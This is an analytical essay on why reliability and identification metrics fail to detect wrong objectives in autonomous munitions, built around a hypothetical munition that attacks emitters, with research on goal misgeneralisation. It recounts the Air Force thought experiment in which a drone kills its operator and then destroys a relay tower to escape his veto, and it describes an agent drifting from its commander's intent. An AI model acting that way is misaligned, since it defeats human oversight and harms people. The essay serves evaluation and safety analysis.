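*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, shows that the exponential model also works for software such as aircraft controls, even though software does not wear out. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − exp(−Ktp). A requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions corresponds to an MTBF of about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait more than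 a million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether less testing would be needed if one extrapolated from the rate at which debugging has improved a program. In an earlier experiment, the probability that one program failed on an input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug and 0.0008 after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the required level and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

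The other method is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish independence at very low failure rates without the enormous test that this method was meant to replace.

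They found an exception for slow systems. A program that receives one input a month, and that testers can run at ten inputs a second, would need an average of only 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

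A programme can afford to fly three hundred sorties, so B's fault is not hidden by a shortage of testing. Butler and Finelli's result matters more to a programme that wants to claim wrong attacks are extremely rare. Such a programme could not fly enough sorties to support the claim and would probably turn to simulation, where a million sorties may cost little. The claim would then depend on whether emitters and designated vehicles separate as often in the simulator as in war.

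### One policy in every munition

Total time on test usually combines hours from several test articles. If 30 munitions fly ten sorties each, testers learn more about engines and wiring than they would from one munition flying 300 sorties, because manufacturing varies. They learn no more about the objective, because all 30 carry the same policy. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015) notes that code responds identically each time it has to support the same function. Chance determines when and how often that happens. Copies of the munition are even less independent than Knight and Leveson's program versions, which had different authors, because the copies share everything they learned in training.

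The table covers ten munitions launched at the same designated vehicle. It compares version B with a hypothetical munition that also makes wrong attacks on 19% of sorties, but whose errors are independent from one munition to the next. For B, it assumes that all ten face the same situation and that each independently has a 0.95 probability of identifying the emitter.

| Ten munitions launched at one vehicle | Independent wrong attacks | Version B |
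|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Chance of no wrong attack | 12% | 80% |
| Chance that all ten attack the wrong vehicle | About 1 in 16 million | 12% |

Both munitions make the same number of wrong attacks on average, so they have the same mean time between wrong attacks. But a commander who assumed that wrong attacks were independent of each other would think ten in one launch practically impossible, when with B this would happen on about one launch in eight.

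Clustering also makes early field experience misleading. After three such launches in unrelated situations, there is a 51% chance that none of B's 30 munitions has attacked the wrong vehicle. If wrong attacks were independent, the chance would be 0.2%. An analyst who counts the launches as 30 trials without a failure will calculate an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of wrong attacks, but the launches have tested the objective only three times.

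### Fixing crashes leaves the objective alone

Weapons developers raise the MTBF by a cycle called test, analyse and fix. They run the system until it fails, find the cause, change the design and test again. The largest gains usually come early, because the most frequent failures appear first. The cycle fixes only failures that occur in the test, and the National Research Council stresses that the gains in reliability are specific to the conditions of use. A system debugged in the cold can fail more often when developers first test it in the heat, even though it has fewer faults than before.

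Suppose the munition crashes once every 10 hours, and the developers' fixes extend this to 100 hours. If the attack comes at the end of a one-hour sortie, the chance that the munition flies long enough to attack rises from 90% to 99%. B's wrong attacks in the field also increase, from about 172 to about 188 per 1,000 launches, as they did with the better seeker.

The U.S. Army's *Reliable Software Statement of Work Language Guidance* (2022) tells programmes to watch how quickly testers discover new defects. If the rate is still rising, the software is immature, and if it has flattened out, the software has met its reliability goals or is on course to. This is good advice about crashes, but B's curve would flatten too, because no one would log the wrong objective as a defect. The guidance includes a definition under which a defect may never cause a failure if the system is never used in a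 way that runs the defective code. B's case is slightly different, because the part of the policy that seeks emitters runs on every sortie and gives the right answer in every test.

If a separating case does turn up and the scorers count the wrong attack, the same cycle can correct the objective through brief retraining.

### Whether the metric was meant for this

A reliability engineer might reply that nobody designed MTBF to find wrong objectives. Commanders can use it to estimate how likely a weapon is to last through a mission and to plan repairs and spare parts. It is better for these purposes than a list of faults. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults improves reliability less than removing one that causes a failure every five years. Zhao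 also says that reliability claims cannot replace separate arguments about safety and security.

The reply is correct about the metric's purpose, but official definitions of failure are wider than the engineer's. The U.S. Army's guidance includes software that keeps running but performs a required function in the wrong way, or takes an irreversible action that contributes to a hazardous event. The Department of Defense counts any inability to perform as intended. A programme that follows these definitions will count wrong attacks as failures and report 300 hours without one, and readers will mistake this for evidence about how the munition chooses targets. Counting wrong attacks makes that mistake more likely, because the report then appears to cover target choice.

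Richard and colleagues describe how a test can meet every process requirement and still not support conclusions about behaviour in the field. The practical answer is to keep reporting mean time between failures, but with the number of separating cases beside it. "At least 100 hours between wrong attacks, from 300 sorties with no separating cases" is accurate, and few people would mistake it for evidence that the weapon has no substitute objective.

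MTBF does register a goal failure when separating cases occur in the test and the rules count what the system does in them. Over 300 sorties in field conditions, B's 57 or so wrong attacks would give a mean of 5.3 hours between them, against a lower bound of 100 hours for A. That difference would be obvious without sophisticated statistics, but someone would still have to act on it. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), half of the 52 major US defence systems that the Pentagon's test office reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, and all 52 went into full-rate production.

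Engineers could not identify the cause from the 5.3-hour figure, because a guidance fault could produce the same result. A wrong objective can also lower the MTBF indirectly. If a munition chased distant emitters until its battery ran out, the loss of power would count as a failure under even the narrowest scoring rules. The engineers might then fit a larger battery instead of correcting the objective.

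## What probability of correct identification measures and what it misses

If a scoring conference doesn't count missed targets as failures, they appear in a separate figure, the probability of correct identification, which is the share of objects of a given kind that the system labels correctly. For the munition, it is 285 out of 300, or 0.95.

### Reading a confusion matrix

Testers calculate the figure from a confusion matrix, a table that compares each object's true identity with the label the system gave it. Suppose two other vehicles, neither transmitting, are in the search area on every test sortie. The munition's seeker labels each vehicle "designated" or "other", and never mistakes either of the other two for the designated one. On average, the 300 sorties produce this matrix.

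| True identity | Labelled "designated" | Labelled "other" or not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated vehicle | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Another vehicle | 0 | 600 | 600 |

Accuracy, the share of all vehicles labeled correctly, is 885/900, or 98.3%. Precision, the share of "designated" labels that are correct, is 285/285, or 100%. Recall, the share of designated vehicles labeled as such, is 285/300, or 95%. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats recall and probability of detection as the same thing. In a larger matrix with a row for each kind of object, the correct labels are on the diagonal. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) defines the probability of detection for a class as its diagonal entry divided by the total for its row. Probability of correct identification therefore means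 recall for one class here.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to inflate. The guidebook's example is a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which is 99.99999% accurate but useless. With 20 other vehicles on each sortie instead of two, a seeker that never found its target would still be 95% accurate. Recall can be inflated in the opposite way, by a seeker that labels every vehicle "designated" and so has a recall of 100%.

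Probability of correct identification can also refer to different calculations. In a competition to find unexploded ordnance on runways, the US Office of Naval Research counted correct classifications only among the objects a system had detected, according to *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024). The munition would score 100% on that measure if its 15 misses were all vehicles it never detected.

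False-alarm rate has more than one definition. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* divides the number of false alarms by the area searched, the time, the number of image frames or another measure of the sensor's coverage. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), which covers systems for detecting drones, divides it by the total number of alarms. If a sensor raises ten alarms over 100 square kilometres and two are false, its false-alarm rate is 0.02 per square kilometre by the first definition and 20% by the second.

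Even the meaning of "identified" varies. The textbook chapter mentions a programme that counted a person on foot as identified once the system had established that he was carrying a large weapon and not lumber or a farm tool. At the gate of a military base, identifying someone could mean establishing his name from his face.

Published scores for military systems are scarce. One of the few is for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists automated target recognition among the project's lines of work, separate from the Maven software platform. In tests that the press reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. Current models are probably better. Scores like these could also be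 either recall over all the objects present or the share of detected objects that were labelled correctly.

### From label to attack

A weapon goes through roughly five steps between sensing something and hitting it. It detects an object, classifies it as, say, a vehicle, identifies the type of vehicle or the individual vehicle, chooses whether to attack it, and engages it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems divides much the same sequence into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Probability of correct identification covers only the first three of the five steps, from detection to identification.

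Measuring only identification was sensible while people decided whether to shoot. Schachter (2020), in *Automatic target recognition*, describes a recogniser as a system that takes in a stream of data and puts out a list of targets, and writes that humans still make the final decision and determine the action. The friend-or-foe system Mode 5, which DOT&E described in 2014, also informs a decision. Just before releasing a weapon, a shooter can send a last query that a friendly transponder will answer even in standby. A valid reply is a strong reason not to shoot, but the lack of one doesn't justify shooting by itself, because a civilian aircraft may not answer either.

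The munition's policy chooses which vehicle to attack. Suppose the seeker also labels each vehicle "transmitting" or "silent", with the same accuracy. Version A attacks the vehicle labelled "designated", and version B attacks the one labelled "transmitting". Both carry the same seeker, so a test of its labels produces the same confusion matrix for both, even if every test case is a separating case, where the two versions attack different vehicles. In those cases, B's seeker correctly labels the designated vehicle, but B attacks another. Unlike mean time between failures, a score based on labels would stay at 0.95.

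Metrics for the later steps can have the same gap. Munitions engineers estimate the probability that a single shot destroys its target, and the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives a simple version:

P(kill) = P(hit) × P(detect) × reliability of the missile × reliability of the weapon

All four factors can be close to 1 for version B. The formula takes for granted that someone has already chosen the right target.

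A correct label can also fail to show whether an object is a lawful target. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) imagines an AI surveillance platform watching a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a model that both civilians and irregular fighters use. A detector that labelled every one "pickup truck" would have a perfect score without showing which of them, if any, was a lawful target. Callahan, who works for Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations of AI models, wants testers to use thousands of such ambiguous scenarios. For proportionality, the legal duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, he argues that no simple accuracy score is enough and that testers should examine which options a system recommends.

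### What a better seeker does

Let p be the probability that the munition identifies its own target, and s the share of field sorties that are separating cases. Then, per sortie:

version A: correct attacks = p, wrong attacks = 0

version B: correct attacks = (1 − s) × p, wrong attacks = s × p

With s at 20%, these formulas give the earlier figures for the improved seeker. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 increases A's correct attacks from 95% to 99% of sorties and B's wrong attacks from 19% to 19.8%. The share of B's attacks that are wrong does not change, because p cancels out of the ratio. Correcting B's objective without improving the seeker would do far more, raising its correct attacks from 76% to 95% of sorties and eliminating its wrong ones.

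The formulas also show when the upgrade stops being worth having. If a wrong attack does h times as much harm as a correct attack does good, B's average value per sortie is:

p × [(1 − s) − h × s]

When h is greater than (1 − s)/s, the bracket is negative and every improvement in p makes B worse. At s = 20% the limit is 4, as before. But s depends partly on the enemy. If the enemy leaves enough transmitters running on other vehicles to raise s to 50%, the limit falls to 1, and an upgrade that was worthwhile when the programme bought it becomes harmful.

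Better identification reduces wrong attacks by a weapon with the right objective. If version A had a poorer seeker and mistook a neighbouring vehicle for the designated one on 4% of sorties, halving that error rate would halve its wrong attacks. But the identification score cannot establish that a munition is version A, so a programme manager who relies on better identification to reduce wrong attacks is assuming that the munition has the right objective.

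### The stop sign and the shade of red

In the example so far, the labels are correct and the fault is in the rule for acting on them. A trained system can also learn to assign a label based on the wrong feature. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes a hypothetical vehicle whose vision component might trigger a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, regardless of shape.

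Researchers have found a similar problem in a real dataset, MSTAR, which is a standard set of radar images of military vehicles. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) reports that the backgrounds of the reference and test images are so alike that recognition rates stay high even when the target is absent from the scene. An algorithm can apparently score well by recognising the ground where a vehicle was parked, so some researchers now crop out the background. MSTAR also includes a decoy object, which researchers could use to test whether an algorithm rejects things that are not targets, but the vast majority of studies leave it out.

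One can read the stop-sign case as a misclassification, and therefore a capability failure. The vehicle has the right rule, which is to stop at stop signs, and follows it correctly, but its vision component has mislabelled a red van as a stop sign. The guidebook favours this reading, since it places the fault in the vision component.

One can also say that the vehicle has a substitute objective, which is to stop at this shade of red rather than at stop signs. On ordinary roads, the two objectives lead to much the same behaviour. A red van distinguishes them, because the vehicle brakes for it smoothly and competently even though it is not a stop sign. If the developers trained a single network to map camera images directly to braking, it may contain no label that could be called false.

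Suppose the rule in version B of the munition is to attack the vehicle labelled "designated", but the seeker has learned to put that label on whatever is transmitting. It would attack the same vehicles as before. The table compares the two faults over 1,000 field sorties, again with two other vehicles on each.

| Where B's fault lies | Designated vehicles labelled correctly | Other vehicles labelled "designated" | Wrong attacks |
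|---|---|---|---|
| In the rule | 950 of 1,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 190 |
| In the label | 760 of 1,000 | 190 of 2,000 | 190 |

A confusion matrix built from data collected in field conditions would show the faulty label but not the faulty rule, and one built from the original 300 sorties would show neither.

The difference matters most for repairing the munition. If the label is at fault, the seeker team can retrain the seeker on images of silent designated vehicles and of other vehicles that are transmitting, and leave the rule alone. If the rule is at fault, retraining the seeker would not prevent any of the 190 wrong attacks, and the developers would have to change what the training rewards or the situations it covers. If the munition uses a single network without separate labels, they would make both repairs at once by training it on cases where the designated vehicle is not the one transmitting,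 with a score tied to the designated vehicle.

Both readings are valid, and which is more useful depends on how the system is built. If it has a separate label that engineers can inspect, "misclassification" is more useful because it points to a part they can retrain. Otherwise, "substitute objective" is more useful because it lets them predict what the system will do the next time the intended and substitute objectives lead to different actions.

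### Scoring the engagement

A tester can score attacks instead of labels by checking whether the munition attacked the designated vehicle. The simplest such score is the number of attacks on the designated vehicle divided by the total number of attacks. In the field, version A scores 100% and version B scores 80%, whether B's fault is in the label or the rule. Testers still need the identification score as well, because a munition that attacked only once in 1,000 sorties would also score 100% if it hit the right vehicle.

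The US Air Force has measures that compare a recogniser's output with what someone asked for. *Definitions and Performance Measures* sets out terminology from the Air Force's research laboratory, in which an operator picks an "assigned target" from a library and the recogniser looks for it. The cue correct rate is the share of the recogniser's reports of that target that are correct. Testers also insert "confusers", objects that resemble a target, and record the percentage that the recogniser rejects. But an assigned target is a type of vehicle, whereas a munition's commander designates an individual vehicle. The measures also score what the recogniser reports to an operator, so they would not detect a munition that reported the right vehicle and attacked another.

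Identification accuracy is harder to measure in combat. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claims that Project Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This finding concerns the outcomes of strikes, which also depend on how many strikes commanders order and whom they choose to attack, so it cannot establish how well Maven labels objects. For the same reason, a high identification score would not show that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

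For systems that learn by trial and error, the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends a different score, the training reward. It calls this the "natural metric", on the grounds that any better metric would also make a better reward. This is doubtful advice for a weapon, because the reward may be at fault. A better metric can also be impractical for training. For example, finding out which vehicle a munition struck may take cameras and trackers on a test range, which is feasible for 300 sorties but not for the millions of attempts that training can require.

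An engagement score still depends on which cases the testers include. Over the original 300 sorties, A and B both score 100%. If three of the 300 are separating cases, B averages 99%, and if all 300 are, B scores zero. Testers can't cover every case, because the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. Adding confusers helps only if the testers choose the right ones. Someone choosing objects that resemble an air defence vehicle would probably pick other armoured vehicles or an inflatable decoy, and would have little reason to put a working transmitter on an ordinary truck.

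## Deciding which kind of failure a test has shown

An engagement score records that a munition attacked the wrong vehicle, but not why. Developers need to know the cause to choose a repair. A better seeker would help a munition that misidentifies vehicles, but would make one that pursues the wrong objective slightly more dangerous. An analyst therefore has to work out, often from a single event, whether the munition lacked an ability or pursued the wrong objective.

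### Five questions about one bad event

In one example, a flight computer crashes in mid-search and ends the sortie. In a second, a munition has the right objective but a poor seeker, which mistakes a neighbouring vehicle for the designated one on 4% of sorties. On one of those sorties, the munition attacks the neighbouring vehicle. In a third, version B attacks a vehicle on the 301st sortie because a range worker has left a radar running on it. The two attacks look the same from the ground, because in both a working munition dives on a vehicle that nobody designated.

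The analyst can ask these questions in order:

1. Could the system have done the right thing here? If a part had stopped working, or the sensors could not register the difference between the two vehicles, the event is a capability failure and the analyst can stop.
2. Does the error repeat across runs? Testers restage the sortie with the same vehicles, designation and software.
3. Does it point the same way each time? A repeated error may scatter over several wrong outcomes or keep producing one of them.
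4. Does it persist when engineers improve the sensing or computing?
5. Does another objective predict the behaviour better than the intended one? The analyst has to name the objective and use it to predict sorties that nobody has flown yet.

The table gives typical answers, assuming that the munition with the faulty computer crashes about once every 10 hours.

| Question | Computer crash | Misidentification | Version B's attack |
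|---|---|---|---|
| Could it have done the right thing? | No | Only if the seeker's image was sharp enough | Yes |
| How often in 20 restaged sorties? | About 2 | About 1 | About 19 |
| Which way does the error point? | No attack | Whichever vehicle looks most like the designated one | Whichever vehicle is transmitting |
| What does a better seeker do? | Nothing | Makes it rarer | Makes it slightly more common |
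| Does another objective predict it better? | No | No | Yes, "attack the emitter" |

We can calculate the fourth row for a simple upgrade in which the munition takes three independent looks instead of one and acts on the majority. The poor seeker's wrong attacks fall from 4% of sorties to about 0.5%, while B's wrong attacks rise from 95% of separating cases to about 99%.

Repetition alone is weak evidence of a goal failure, because many capability failures also repeat exactly. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) describes six F-22 fighters that lost their navigation and parts of their communications and fuel systems when they crossed the international date line in 2007. The fault would presumably have recurred at every crossing, but it did not serve any goal the aircraft were pursuing.

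A broken part can cause errors that always go in the same direction. If the munition's camera sat a few degrees out of line, it might hit the vehicle to the left of the designated one every time, and the objective "attack the vehicle on the left" would predict those attacks very well. Straightening the camera would end them, but no adjustment to B's camera would stop it attacking emitters. This is why testers ask whether better sensing would fix the error before they look for another objective.

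### Finding out whether the system was able to do better

For Shah and colleagues, a system is capable of a task if brief retraining is enough to make it do the task, so testers can settle by experiment whether a munition that failed had the ability to succeed. They could retrain a copy of the munition's policy on sorties where the emitter is not the designated vehicle. If the original training took a million simulated sorties and the correction takes 2,000, the munition already had the ability, but if the correction takes half a million, it probably did not. Shah and colleagues give no threshold between these figures.

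Sometimes the failure itself shows which kind it is. In one experiment, researchers gave the large language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with two unknown values that it had to ask for. When they then asked it to add 6 and 2, it first asked what 6 was and then gave the correct sum. The correct sum showed that it could add, but the examples had led it to ask at least one question before answering, whether or not it needed to.

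The equivalent for the munition is a flight recording in which the seeker finds the designated vehicle and labels it correctly, but the munition turns away to attack another. An analyst with that recording can answer the first question without retraining. If the seeker mislabels the vehicle instead, the recording will not help, and the analyst will need the retraining experiment.

### Agent and device explanations

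To answer the last question, the analyst has to compare explanations. Langosco and colleagues do this formally by calculating whether a path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed rule. Orseau, McGill and Legg introduced the method in *Agents and Devices* (2018), building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can describe the same system by its mechanism or by its beliefs and goals.

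In the small grid Langosco and colleagues used, the candidate goals were all the squares the agent could reach. The calculation classified the policy that went to the goal's old position as an agent, but it gave the same result for a policy that always found the goal.

The comparison therefore shows only that a system is competently pursuing something. Low reward then shows that this is not the intended goal, and Bayes' rule indicates what it is:

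P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × prior weight of goal

An analyst can do a small version of this by hand. After 300 sorties without a wrong attack, a munition with the right objective probably attacks the wrong target on at most about 1% of sorties. A munition that attacks emitters would have had a 95% chance of attacking the second vehicle on the 301st sortie. The attack therefore multiplies the odds of the emitter explanation by about 95. If the analyst gave that explanation a 1% chance beforehand, it now has a chance of about 49%, which justifies flying more sorties but doesn't settle the question. If testers then move the transmitter to a third vehicle and the munition attacks that one, the chance rises to about 99%.

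The 1% figure comes from sorties in which the only emitter was on the designated vehicle. If a stray transmission can also disturb the seeker's electronics, a munition with the right objective might err much more often near such a transmission, and each attack would be weaker evidence of a wrong objective.

An analyst can also invent an objective to fit almost any single event. For example, the vehicle that B attacked may have been the largest or the nearest to the road. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring a non-trivial task on which the system scores nearly as well as possible.

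Langosco and colleagues had to choose between two possible goals for their coin-collecting agent. It ran to the end of each level, so it might have learned to move right or to reach the wall there. They made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, as expected if it had learned to move right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest ratings to positions just before the wall, so someone who had inspected only that part would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

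It may not be clear whether B is an agent or a device, since one could call it a device that follows the fixed rule "Steer towards the strongest radar signal". The result of the calculation would then depend on how much weight the analyst gave to simple rules beforehand. This matters little for the test report, because we would expect the same attacks whether B follows the rule or pursues the objective.

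### Consistent and scattered errors

The questions about repetition and direction also have a formal counterpart. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is the spread of individual results around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. At 0, the model makes the same error every time, and at 1 its errors have no consistent direction.

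The table applies one of their error measures, the Brier score, to a separating case with three vehicles. Each run becomes a list of four numbers, one for each possible outcome, with a 1 for the outcome that happened and a 0 for the others. The error is the squared distance between this list and the correct one.

| Munition | Designated vehicle | Emitter | Third vehicle | No attack | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
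|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 95% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 95% |
| Version B | 0% | 95% | 0% | 5% | 1.905 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Picks a vehicle at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% |
| Always crashes here | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0% |

A and B have the same variance and differ only in bias. But a munition that always crashes in this situation is even more consistent than B. A low variance share therefore means the error is systematic, and the analyst still needs the other questions to find out whether a wrong objective caused it.

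Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge and software repair, and they ran nearly every task at least 30 times. Across all of these, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Long reasoning might simply be a sign of a hard question. To check this, researchers split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were still much more scattered, though about equally accurate. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest.

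They also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. An analyst can therefore identify an error as scatter if combining several independent runs or sensor readings removes it.

From these results, the researchers predict that failures of very capable AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Version B is not a counterexample, because they believe the training objectives in their own tasks had no meaningful fault. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. They worry that the second kind would come to dominate where designers specify objectives badly. If B's developers rewarded it for hitting emitters, its error is of the second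 kind.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique of the prediction, argues that a high variance share does not rule out a wrong goal and that a rock is extremely coherent by this measure. Its example is a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in.

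That is fair if the bias is small in every situation, but a pooled figure cannot show that it is. If 1% of the pooled sorties are separating cases, about 80% of B's total error is variance, nearly all of it from missed targets, and B looks like a munition with mostly random faults. If 20% are separating cases, variance falls to about 20% of the total, even though B's objective is the same. Testers should therefore calculate the split separately for each situation.

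Other critics accept the measurement but dispute what it means. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that scattered errors have several causes that need different fixes. According to *From drift to hot mess failures*, an author of the paper later proposed calling the measure something like "cross-sample error-consistency". This name is better for weapons testers because they might take "coherent" to mean that a system has a goal.

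### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

All these methods assume that the system is reasonably good at pursuing whatever its goal is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour cannot justify this assumption. The paper is about how machines might learn what people want, but the proof applies to any system that acts.

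Suppose a munition flies over one vehicle at a time and can either attack or hold fire. It attacks every vehicle that is transmitting and spares every silent one. The table shows how each option scores under two opposite goals.

| Vehicle | Action | Goal: destroy emitters, spare the rest | Goal: spare emitters, destroy the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Attack | +1 | −1 |
| Transmitting | Hold fire | −1 | +1 |
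| Silent | Attack | −1 | +1 |
| Silent | Hold fire | +1 | −1 |

A skilled munition with the goal of destroying emitters always takes the action that scores higher on that goal, so it attacks emitters and spares silent vehicles. An incompetent munition with the opposite goal behaves the same way if it always takes the action that scores lower on its own goal. More sorties cannot distinguish the two, because they act alike in every possible situation.

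In general, let R be a reward and p a planner, meaning whatever turns a reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that policy anyway. B's behaviour is therefore compatible with the commander's own objective and a planner that always goes for the emitter. A manufacturer could argue that B has the right goal and only its planning is defective, and nothing in the flight data would refute this.

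Choosing the simplest explanation does not help decide which kind of failure occurred. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to that length, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, such as no goal and a planner that attacks emitters whatever its goal.

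Restoring the distinction takes what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about likely goals and reasonable competence that observation cannot supply. A weapons analyst needs at least these:

- The system is roughly competent at its own goal, and its mistakes become rarer as they become more costly to that goal. This excludes the bungling munition and the manufacturer's defence. The usual agent calculation already includes something like it, by making paths with a higher reward more probable.
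- The goal comes from a short list that the analyst can state in advance, such as "the designated vehicle", "the emitter" or "the largest vehicle". Otherwise, "do whatever the munition does" would be a goal that fits perfectly.
- An upgrade to the sensors or the computing makes the system better at its goal without changing the goal. A skilled emitter hunter would then hit more emitters after the upgrade, while the bungler would begin to spare them.

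These assumptions are reasonable for a munition, but the training record does not prove them, because training rewards behaviour and both explanations produce the same behaviour. The assumption about competence is also unreliable when a fault is systematic, as with the misaligned camera. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about people, whose errors are often biased in one direction.

Retraining and upgrades give the analyst evidence that the proof does not cover, because they change the system instead of just observing it. Two munitions could behave identically and still need very different amounts of retraining. Examining the system's internals may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want to win money and think her cards are better than Bob's, or she may want Bob to win and think he will because he seems confident.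 Someone who could read her decision procedure could tell which, if the labels in it were accurate. A trained network has no such labels, and in the coin-collecting agent, two parts of the same network indicated different goals.

### The sceptical case

For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) surveyed the literature and interviewed six AI researchers who work on such risks. She found the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak and speculative. All the examples she found were demonstrations, and none involved a deployed system or real-world harm. Researchers could observe only behaviour, so the examples did not establish that any system had learned a goal. One interviewee suggested that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic. A sceptic could conclude from this that analysts should stop talking about goals.

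Hadshar also argues that a wrong goal often looks like incompetence. Her example is a system that learned from its training images that tumours photographed beside a ruler are malignant. It was good at detecting rulers, but on more varied images it would be bad at diagnosis. She concludes that developers are unlikely to deploy systems with very wrong goals, because such systems would perform poorly.

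That conclusion depends on testing with the varied images. The munition's 300 sorties were like a test in which a ruler appears beside every malignant tumour and no harmless one, so B passed.

The evidence has also grown since 2023. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which software agents gradually departed from their assigned goals under pressure from their environment or during long tasks. This evidence comes only from experiments, so Hadshar's point about deployed systems still holds.

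Hadshar herself gives the main reply to the doubt about learned goals, which is that a capable system is functionally misaligned if it behaves as though it had the wrong goal, whatever is going on inside it. For a weapon, functional misalignment is enough to act on. If "attack the emitter" correctly predicts what B does in 19 of the next 20 separating cases, a commander has good reason to keep B away from stray transmitters, whether B has a goal or a heuristic.

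The sceptic is right that the word can suggest too much. B's attacks give no reason to expect B to resist retraining or deceive its operators. An analyst who writes "goal failure" should state the predictions the term summarises and how many of them testers have checked.

### A drone that never flew and a plan that changed

The best-known military example of a wrong goal is not a test result. Wood recounts that the *Guardian* reported on June 1, 2023 that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed the Air Force's AI testing, had described a drone that earned points for destroying enemy air defences. In his account, the drone killed its operator because he vetoed some of the attacks. When it was told not to kill him, it destroyed the tower that relayed his commands.

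The Air Force denied it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had been describing a thought experiment, and that the outcome was plausible without running it. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, and an analyst should not count it as a goal failure.

The imaginary drone does illustrate what strong evidence of goal failure would look like. It took two quite different actions, the second as soon as someone blocked the first, and both removed the operator's veto. A broken part would be unlikely to cause that switch, but a drone trying to maximise points would be expected to make it. Wood argues that testing exists to find such behaviour, and that a public outcry over every bad result would encourage developers to hide them. A developer who feared the words "goal failure" would have a similar reason to call B's attack a misidentification.

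Richard and colleagues give a harder case, also invented. A software agent helps to coordinate a campaign across strategic, operational and tactical headquarters, and it reorders priorities as the situation changes, without waiting for a request. When it moves a task down the list, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence, or it may have misread the commander's intent and drifted from its objective. The output is the same in both cases, and units at lower levels receive new tasks before anyone knows which happened.

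Repeated tests need careful interpretation because the agent accumulates memory and may not be the same system the next day. Richard and colleagues recommend repeated runs with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, to learn how much the agent's plans vary anyway. If the plans change by more than that, analysts can trace which reports and memories the agent used, replay the run with recorded inputs instead of live ones, or change one item in its memory at a time while keeping everything else constant.

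Each method has a limit. A trace lists what the agent consulted, but not which item changed its plan. A replay reproduces only recorded interactions. Altering the memory can identify a cause only if the system recorded each item's source when storing it, which few systems do.

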